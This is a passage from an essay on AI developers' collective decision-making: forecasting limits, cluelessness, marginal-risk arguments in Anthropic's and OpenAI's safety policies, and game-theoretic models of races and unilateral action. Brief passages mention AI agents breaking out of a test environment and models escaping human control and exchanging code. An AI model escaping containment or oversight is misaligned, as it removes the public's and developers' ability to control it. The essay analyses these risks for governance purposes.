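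These forecasters were mostly right about the direction of change but wrong about its timing. A developer can tolerate such errors if it can revisit the decision. When planning safeguards for the next model, for example, it can look at the latest tests and adjust. A two-year plan that depends on when AI will automate research is much less reliable, because the people who work hardest on that question changed their estimate by a year or more in under three months.

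Forecasters can get even the direction of AI's effects on people's work and lives wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR in which 16 programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers expected the tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but even afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

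The trial was small and its tools are long out of date, so it doesn't show how useful AI is now. But it is a reason to doubt surveys in which staff report how much AI helps them, and both Anthropic and the AI Futures Project have relied on such surveys. It also shows how hard it is to forecast social effects even in a favourable case, where the effect was immediate and the people concerned could watch it happen.

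### Cluelessness

More evidence and better methods could reduce all the errors described so far. But some philosophers think no evidence could show what an action's most distant effects will be, a problem they call cluelessness.

James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of their acts. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman during a raid and could not have known that she would be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Everyone else is in the same position, because almost anything a person does changes when other people meet and have children, and therefore who is born. Those people then affect everyone after them. If the total consequences decide whether an act is right, as consequentialism holds, then nobody has much idea whether any act is right. Lenman considers this a serious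 objection to consequentialism.

Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that unforeseeable effects often give no reason to prefer one option to another. If a developer can announce a product at nine o'clock or at ten, the choice will alter who gets stuck in traffic, who meets whom and eventually who is born, and it could lead to a tyrant or a great scientist. But the developer has no reason to think that one time is more likely than the other to lead to either outcome. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel in expectation, and the developer can choose whichever time is convenient. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

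Complex cases lack this symmetry. There are specific reasons to think that one option's indirect effects will be much better, other specific reasons to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's main example is giving to charities that save lives. Saving a child's life has an obvious benefit, but it also affects the size of the population, which may help or harm people for generations. Major decisions by frontier developers look similar. A delay might encourage rivals to be careful or hand the lead to a reckless one, and there are real arguments for both predictions.

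To see why this matters, imagine a developer deciding whether to release a model. The effects it can measure come to a net benefit of 10 units. The release might also alarm governments into a lasting international agreement on AI, worth 1,000 units, or it might set off a race among rivals that costs 1,000. If *p* is the probability that it causes the agreement and *q* the probability that it causes the race, then the expected value of releasing the model, compared with withholding it, is

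$$10 + 1000\,(p - q)$$

Suppose that well-informed people disagree about both probabilities, and that the evidence permits anything from 2% to 6% for each.

| Probability of the agreement, *p* | Probability of the race, *q* | Expected value of releasing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6% | 2% | +50 |
| 4% | 4% | +10 |
| 2% | 6% | −30 |

The release does harm on balance whenever *q* exceeds *p* by more than one percentage point, and nobody can estimate *p* and *q* that precisely. Even if the developer doubled the measurable benefit to 20, the net effect could still be anywhere from −20 to +60. The benefit would have to exceed 40 for the release to do more good than harm on every reasonable view.

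The developer might take the middle row, which gives +10, and release the model. People who think a rational person always has a precise probability for everything will say that the developer has to act on some number, and that a best guess is better than none. Their opponents reply that the evidence does not favor the middle row. A developer that guessed 3.4% for the agreement and 4.6% for the race would have been just as reasonable, and it would have got −2. They think an honest description of the developer's state of mind would give the whole range of probabilities.

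In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen works out what follows from that view under a permissive rule, which rules out an option only if another is better on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. He argues that, under this rule, someone who cares about all the consequences need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which protects people from a deadly disease, to giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. His reason is that the indirect effects of saving lives are too large and too obscure. In the example above, the same rule permits the developer either to release the model or to withhold it, even after the calculation is complete.

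A more cautious rule judges each option by its worst reasonable expected value. This does not break the tie, because the result depends on which option the developer treats as the baseline. If withholding counts as zero, releasing scores −30 and loses, but if releasing counts as zero, withholding scores −50 and loses. To choose on grounds of caution, the developer would have to know how bad the world could be under each option, and the difference between the two does not show this.

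### How much a developer can still work out

Some people reply that near-term effects are enough to act on. They are right in simple cases, because the distant effects cancel out. They may also be right when the near-term effects are very large. For example, a company that finds intruders copying its model weights does not need to predict the distant effects of shutting them out before it does so.

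The reply works less well for decisions such as a long delay, where there are specific arguments about indirect effects on both sides. Leaving these effects out amounts to assuming that they sum to zero. A developer could still defend leaving them out by arguing that people are responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen. Lenman himself thought that ordinary decent people rightly concern themselves with the consequences they can see. On this view, OpenAI should be held responsible for a test environment that failed to contain its agents, but not for the break-ins' eventual effects on world politics. However, this view replaces the demand that developers weigh all the global consequences with a narrower duty to investigate the foreseeable risks, and METR's reviews show that even this takes a lot of work.

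Others reply that severe risks outweigh everything else. Greaves and William MacAskill make a version of this argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Most effects of an action are harder to predict the further ahead they lie, but extinction is permanent. If an action makes extinction less likely, people can already identify its most important effect on the far future.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm, and better security around model weights would make it less likely by between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. The improvement would then be worth between 100 and 300 units. It would clearly be worth making even if its side effects were as uncertain as those of the release, which could change the result by 40 units in either direction. This is a strong argument for actions that, on every reasonable view, lower the risk.

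The argument is much weaker when people disagree about whether an action lowers the risk at all. If a delay could lower the probability of catastrophe by as much as 0.3 points or raise it by as much as 0.1, its value lies between +300 and −100. The high stakes make the disagreement more important but do not resolve it. The argument also assumes that the future is worth preserving. Most people believe that it is, but someone who expected a surviving civilisation to contain more suffering than happiness would reverse the sign of the whole calculation.

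The remaining reply to those who use cluelessness to argue for coordinated rules is that whoever chooses the rules cannot foresee the long run either. A legislator who wants every developer to wait three months before each release cannot predict how that will affect the balance of power in 2050 or which companies it will help entrench. If cluelessness prevents developers from calculating the consequences of their decisions, it should equally prevent anyone from choosing rules by their total consequences.

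This is correct about the distant future, but a rule-maker can remove some of the nearer uncertainty. In the release example, much of the trouble came from not knowing whether rivals would start a race. Suppose an enforceable rule limited how fast all of them could go, lowering the probability of a race from 2–6% to 1–2%. The expected value of the release would then lie between +10 and +60, and the developer could go ahead on any reasonable view of the probabilities. The rule would achieve this by limiting what rivals could do, without making the developer any better at predicting them. It would limit only the rivals it reached, and the rule-maker would still have to work out where to set the limit.

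## Weighing a company's own risk against its rivals'

When frontier developers cannot estimate the full effects of a decision, they can use marginal risk as a shortcut. A model's marginal risk is the danger it would add to the danger that other models already create or soon will. Its absolute risk is the danger it poses in itself, whatever else is available. A company estimates marginal risk by comparing its model with the alternatives. This comparison leaves out how rivals and governments will respond, the value of extra time, and long-run effects.

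Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to some comparison with competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers think marginal risk, the risk a release adds to a baseline, is generally a sensible measure, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to quantify. But they worry about companies using rivals' models as the baseline.

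### The choice of baseline

Suppose amateurs who try to break into a hospital's network succeed 5% of the time without AI, 20% with the best model on sale, and 24% with a new model a company is about to release. In six months, rivals will probably release models that raise the figure to 25%.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Success rate with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
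| No AI | 5% | 24% | 19 points |
| Existing models | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Models expected in six months | 25% | 25% | none |

The same release looks reckless, tolerable or harmless, depending on the row. Each figure is correct, but they measure different things. The 19 points measure how dangerous the tool is, and the 4 points measure what changes on the day of release. The zero applies only once the rivals' models arrive. If amateurs make ten attempts a month, the release will cause about 2.4 extra break-ins in the six months before then.

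A baseline that includes the models rivals are expected to release also depends on a forecast, and the company making the forecast may help cause the releases it predicts. If a rival rushes out a model because the company released first, that model would not otherwise have been available so soon. Counting it in the baseline hides an effect of the company's own release.

A company can avoid some of these problems by comparing its model with those available at a fixed date in the past, because that baseline doesn't change when other companies release dangerous models. Anthropic does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a model could replace a scarce, world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

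At the other extreme, a model reaches the "critical" threshold in Meta's 2025 framework only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because each company could point to the other's. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Such comparisons are common in other industries, but a competitor's poorer safety does not usually entitle a company to relax its own precautions. A principle used in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

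### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as helping someone make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready or pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still limited absolute risk, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

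Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many people took the promise as binding.

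Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company gave up a firm limit because of a forecast about its rivals, which is the kind of forecast developers find hardest to make.

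Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. It said its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty made the evidence weak.

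Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's conclusion that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund also explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force the company to pay for costly safeguards or even to pause.

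Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Once AI can dramatically accelerate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central records of all its critical development work, and use AI to search those records for signs of trouble. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by powerful states would be unlikely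 to cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own.

The recommendation would also be easier to meet if everyone adopted it. Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

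Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did less. Under this division, it now starts with weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. If Anthropic was never going to pause, they think it is better for the company to say so than to keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that every increase in risk was small. But they also think that a company that stopped work would have credibly signalled to governments that it thought the danger was serious. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not, in their view, provoke the same reaction.

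### What Anthropic must do to use the argument

Anthropic still assesses absolute risk in its regular risk reports. It has undertaken to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the danger from everyone else's. If it judges that the absolute risk from the industry's models is high, and it justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also cover four further matters:

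- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits would come from keeping its models available or developing stronger ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve these reports. When the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The trust is a body of independent trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors. This is a real check because it brings in people who do not run the business day to day. But it could fail at the first step, because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, presumably including whether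 the argument's role was major or only partial.

An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
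| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

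Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgement. Because of the policy's wording, this missing information can affect what Anthropic is committed to do. Suppose two competitors are close behind Anthropic, one careful and the other secretive. Anthropic is not clearly ahead and cannot show that every competitor is safe, so it has no commitment to delay. Yet a close race against at least one company that may not be careful is exactly the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy.

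Companies also have reasons to hide the missing information. Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of METR's published assessment, so a rival with a similar policy would have had only the rest to judge whether Anthropic had a highly capable model. If every developer protects its secrets this way, none of them will get the strong evidence that such commitments depend on.

These questions became more pressing on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the threshold counts as met if Anthropic expects AI to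 double the pace of progress. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

The first situation in the table has two conditions. One is already met if Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model imminently. The other requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Such evidence will be scarce if Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though this depends on how Anthropic interprets "soon".

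Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. One revision made clear that the company may pause even when none of the three situations applies, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. Another narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not consider that threshold met if AI was greatly speeding up its work but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

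### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its safety framework in April 2025. The section applies when another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's two levels of serious danger, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models in the same area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

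These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer should keep safeguards from falling without limit, but it still allows a large drop. If three companies with safeguards rated 9, 8 and 3 out of 10 all had OpenAI's clause, the first two could lower theirs to just above 3 without breaking that requirement. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest.

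OpenAI's main protection against this is the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully. To apply it, the company has to know how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are and what would happen if it weakened its own. Mistakes are likely at every step. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep their safeguards secret. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it may weaken its own, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

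Weaker safeguards on a second model often add to the danger, even with perfect information. Williams and colleagues point out that a second unguarded model is redundant for criminals only if they know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The researchers doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because criminals can do more damage by combining models with different strengths.

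The existence of rivals' models is an even weaker justification for risking accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second one that does the same harms a different group of users. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and nearly 8% with eight. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

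The brief uses an analogy to show that a frontier developer could share responsibility for a catastrophe it contributed to, even if it is right that its own restraint would have made no difference. A man works at five asbestos mines, and the dust from any two of them is enough to give him a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that protecting him would not have saved him, because dust from the other four would still have killed him. If that excuse were good enough, nobody would be responsible for his death. Some courts reject it and hold every owner liable.

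### How small increases accumulate

When companies compare each release with existing models, every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1%, and eight companies in turn release models that each add 10% to the existing risk. Each company can call its own contribution small. After the eighth release the probability is

$$1\% \times 1.1^8 \approx 2.14\%$$

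so the risk has more than doubled although nobody increased it by more than a tenth. The additions also grow. The first release adds 0.10 percentage points and the eighth adds 0.19, but both count as 10%. Three companies that each released two major models a year would reach the eighth release in 16 months.

Errors that would be easy to miss in a single assessment can change the result substantially. If each release actually adds 15%, the risk triples. Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating, and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of similar "risk creep".

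The risk does not have to rise in this way. If better defences removed a tenth of the danger after each release, the yearly probability would end slightly below where it started, at about 0.92%. But a company can't tell from its own marginal assessment whether the total risk is rising, so somebody has to keep track of it.

A limit on the total risk would stop the process. If the developers agreed that it must not exceed 1.5%, the first four releases would be acceptable, because they would bring it to 1.46%, but the fifth would not, because it would raise it to 1.61%. The fifth company could fairly complain that its model increased the risk by no greater a percentage than the first. The companies would have to decide how to share the permitted risk, but at least the increases would no longer go unnoticed.

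### The race to the top

Marginal-risk arguments usually serve to show that a company does little extra harm. Amodei goes further and claims that Anthropic reduces the total risk by existing and leading. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In his account, other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented recruits and sometimes customers, so competitors have to match them. Its published risk analyses help the public and governments oversee the industry.

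The idea is to show that careful practices are possible and to use competition to spread them. He denies that this means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Some evidence suggests that safety practices do spread. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies introduced similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies had adopted such frameworks by early 2026, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, but the timing fits Amodei's account.

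The timing also fits a less flattering explanation, that other companies copied Anthropic. Anthropic broadened its exception for rivals' behaviour in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with some reference to marginal risk in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April. The earlier OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks did not contain the idea. The sequence does not prove copying, but companies that imitate Anthropic's safeguards can also imitate its exceptions. Williams and Freund worry that others will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its new reports and public safety goals.

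Amodei also defends the strategy by pointing to what Anthropic has given up. He says the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled by China, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. They are weak evidence about total risk, which also depends on what its competitors did during those four months.

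The pressure a careful company puts on its rivals could easily outweigh the benefit of its example. Suppose three companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 15% in all. A fourth, more careful company adds a 2% risk, but its example reduces each of the others to 4%, so the total falls to about 14%. If its presence also makes the others hurry, and this raises each of their risks by half a percentage point, the total rises to about 15.5%, which is higher than it would have been without the fourth company.

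Amodei thinks the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, even though leading speeds up AI development, but that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that if Anthropic could improve the industry's standards from second place, it does not have to be at the front, where it does most to speed everyone up.

Mowshowitz's deeper disagreement is that the strategy makes sense only if careful engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks of superintelligence to an acceptable level, and he thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the industry's best practices are still badly inadequate, it does not help much for every company to adopt them while racing towards something they cannot control. He also suspects that recruits may exaggerate their admiration for Anthropic's practices, since fitting in with the company's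 culture helps them get hired. That could mislead its competitors about which practices matter to the people they want to employ.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a more public attack in November 2026, a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The central charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

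The charge exposes a conflict between Anthropic's two main arguments. To do the most to raise the industry's standards, Anthropic has to lead. But the further ahead it is, the harder it is to argue that its models add little to the existing danger, because no other existing model is as capable. It has to argue instead that rivals will build comparable models later, and its lead may make those models arrive sooner. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead is a sensible answer in principle, but it leaves room for the company to keep going when it is a few months ahead and unsure of its rivals' plans.

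### The opposite conclusion from the same premise

Some of the strongest opponents of frontier development agree with Anthropic that if one company stopped, others would take its place. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They do not think that one company or even one country could prevent this by stopping alone, so they conclude that governments must agree to stop everyone from building it.

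The shared premise implies only that a company would achieve little by stopping alone. The case for continuing also depends on a general halt being unattainable or undesirable. Amodei believes it is both, partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely. Someone who thought AI could not be made safe in time would see a rival's readiness to continue as a reason to restrain the rival too.

Whichever of them is right about a halt, a company that considers its own restraint useless because others would not follow should welcome a law that makes them follow. Williams and Freund made this point about Anthropic in early 2026, when they thought it was doing less to obtain stronger regulation than its own reasoning implied it should. Amodei has since published legislative proposals that include speed limits on AI development. A company that cited its rivals' behaviour to justify its own risks,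 and then opposed adequate rules for all of them, would help preserve the situation it used as its excuse.

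## How sound individual decisions can produce a bad joint result

The collective action problem can arise even when every developer correctly predicts what the others will do. Each developer could deal with poor forecasting by improving its own estimates, but that would not remove the collective action problem.

### Two developers who both choose well

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. If both push, the outcome is worth 10. If neither pushes it is worth 6, and if only one pushes it is worth 0. Two AI developers could be in the same position, with pushing standing for adopting a costly safeguard that protects the public only if both adopt it. If only one adopts it, the careless company takes the lead.

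| | B adopts the safeguard | B does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A adopts the safeguard** | 10 | 0 |
| **A does not** | 0 | 6 |

The numbers are values for the whole world, and both companies care only about those values. Suppose A correctly predicts that B will not adopt the safeguard. The result will then be 0 if A adopts it and 6 if A does not, so A does not adopt it. B correctly predicts A's decision and, for the same reason, does not adopt it either. Each company has chosen the best response to the other, and neither is mistaken about the facts, but the result is 6 when it would have been 10 if both had adopted the safeguard.

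Regan was criticizing act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the person would have better consequences. Both companies satisfy the theory when they get 10, but also when they get 6. Regan thought many ordinary cases, such as paying taxes and saving scarce resources, have the same structure. Similarly, two developers that each promise in their safety frameworks to adopt stronger safeguards once the other has them could both keep their promises and stay at 6 indefinitely.

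It seems obvious that both should adopt the safeguard. Regan agrees, but points out that act utilitarianism is not what makes it obvious, because under that theory A should hold back whenever B does. If each assumes that the other is equally likely to adopt the safeguard or not, both adopt it, since adopting has an expected value of 5 and not adopting 3. But the same assumption can also lead to a bad result. Suppose the world instead gets 5 when A adopts the safeguard alone. A still adopts it (7.5 against 3), but B now does not (5 against 5.5), and the result is 5, which is worse than if neither had adopted it.

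In the original table, A should adopt the safeguard if the probability *p* that B will do so satisfies

$$10p > 6(1-p)$$

which means that *p* must be above 37.5%. Better research into the safeguard itself would not tell A whether B has reached that level. B is making the same calculation about A.

An agreement between real companies would often prevent this result, but it helps only if it makes each side expect the other to comply. Regan argues that if both break the agreement, each has still done the best it could given that the other broke it. A rule for this kind of case therefore has to make compliance predictable, for instance by naming one safeguard and one date for everybody.

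Sometimes it also has to give companies different jobs. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 3 if both act, 4 if exactly one acts and 0 if neither does. Two developers deciding whether to build the same testing tool might be in this position. Telling both to build it gives 3. Telling each to build it with the same probability gives at most 3.2 on average, when the probability is 80%. To guarantee 4, someone has to say which company will build it.

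In Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short commentary on the theory, explains that if Poof has already decided not to push, Whiff should not push either. Following the theory requires far less information than forecasting worldwide effects, but a developer still has to know which of its rivals are willing to co-operate.

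The economist John Harsanyi thought people should choose rules instead of individual acts. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), he explains that an act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given, while a rule utilitarian assumes that all the other utilitarians will use the same strategy she does. In the table above, a rule utilitarian therefore compares only the cell where both companies adopt the safeguard with the cell where neither does, and she adopts it. She gets 10 if the other company reasons the same way and 0 if it does not.

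In one of Harsanyi's examples, 1,000 voters all favour a measure that will pass only if every one of them votes. He expected act utilitarians to stay at home unless they were reasonably sure that all the others would vote, and rule utilitarians to vote. *Consequentialism and voting*, a philosopher's blog post, disputes the claim about act utilitarians. If the measure's benefit is 2,000 units and the burden of each vote is 1, an act utilitarian should vote as long as there is at least a one in 2,000 chance that the other 999 will. Even that small chance requires each of the others to be about 99.2% likely to vote, if their decisions are independent.

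The post also describes a weakness in the rule. If somebody will probably miss the vote through illness or forgetfulness, a society of loyal voters loses nearly 1,000 units every time and gains 2,000 less than half the time, so it would do better to stay at home. An AI agreement that fails unless every developer in the world complies has the same weakness. An agreement that still does some good when a few developers stay out is much safer to join.

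Whiff and Poof choose once and cannot talk to each other. A few large developers that watch one another for years should find it easier to reach the better result, provided they want the same thing and the law lets them discuss it.

### One optimist among five

Developers with the same goals may still disagree about the facts. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants the common good, estimates the action's value with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

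Suppose that five developers could each publish the weights of the same dangerous model. Publication has a true value of −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A developer approves publication only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the *N* developers does so is

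$$P = 1 - F(1)^N = 1 - 0.841^5 \approx 58\%$$

where *F*(1) is the probability that an error is below 1. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased, and the average of the five estimates is likely to be negative. But once the weights are public, the other four developers' better judgement makes no difference. If three such decisions come up in turn, the chance of at least one harmful publication is about 93%.

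If publication required a majority, it would go ahead only 3% of the time. This depends on the errors being independent, and real developers' errors are surely not. They hire one another's staff, read the same papers and rely on some of the same outside evaluators. Sharing part of the error makes a lone mistake less likely but a majority mistake more likely:

| Share of each developer's error variance common to all five | At least one approves | A majority approves |
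|---|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

In the bottom row, the five developers are in effect one, so voting achieves nothing. A rule that requires several approvals should therefore favor reviewers who use different evidence and methods, even if each is no more accurate than the developers.

Developers can also correct for the problem without a vote by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of such actions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for a group of four is 1 instead of 0. The higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from 50% to about 9%, while the chance that somebody takes an action worth +1 falls only from over 99% to 94%. A developer using this method has to know roughly how many others could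 act, but doesn't need to know their estimates.

Majority rule works less well when the action is only slightly good. If an action is worth +0.2, a majority of five would refuse it 35% of the time, but if each could act alone, all five would hold back only about 1% of the time. Shared pessimism does more harm. Suppose the value of publishing a new safety technique is +0.5, but all five developers underestimate it by one unit because they are thinking about the rivals it would help. A majority would then block publication 83% of the time.

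A vote among those able to act also leaves out nearly everyone the action would affect, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. It may also leave out people who judged the action harmful and so never acquired the means to take it. A vote among frontier developers, for example, would exclude any company that had decided a dangerous model was not worth building. Their most awkward example for such a vote is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. An employee who knows of a concealed danger should not need approval from most of the industry to report it.

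The same arithmetic works in reverse when every party can block an action. Suppose a joint slowdown would be worth +1 but needs the consent of all five developers. If each misjudges it 16% of the time, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses and the slowdown fails. If the consent of four were enough, it would go ahead 82% of the time. Making it easy for one company to stop an agreement like this one therefore harms the public, even though making it easy for one company to stop a release protects it.

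The model fits the publication of weights or methods well, because a single release makes them available to everyone and nobody can take it back. Two outsiders released a copy of GPT-2, for example, though no great harm followed. The model fits a training race less well, because each additional developer adds to the danger instead of causing all of it, and each has a large commercial stake in the decision.

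### When it pays to cut corners

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses that interest as a formula for two competing economies. Each one's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Suppose the multiple is 1, a careful economy gains 1 unit of capability in a year, and one that neglects alignment gains 3. If both are careful, each scores 1 − 1 = 0. If only one neglects alignment, it scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the other scores 1 − 3 = −2. Neglecting alignment is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so both do it. Each then scores 3 − 3 = 0, so they have given up safety without gaining an advantage. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from Regan's case because each side would rather neglect alignment even if it knew the other would not.

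That formula leaves out the possibility of a disaster, which one might expect to make everyone careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes that possibility in a model where *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

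A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

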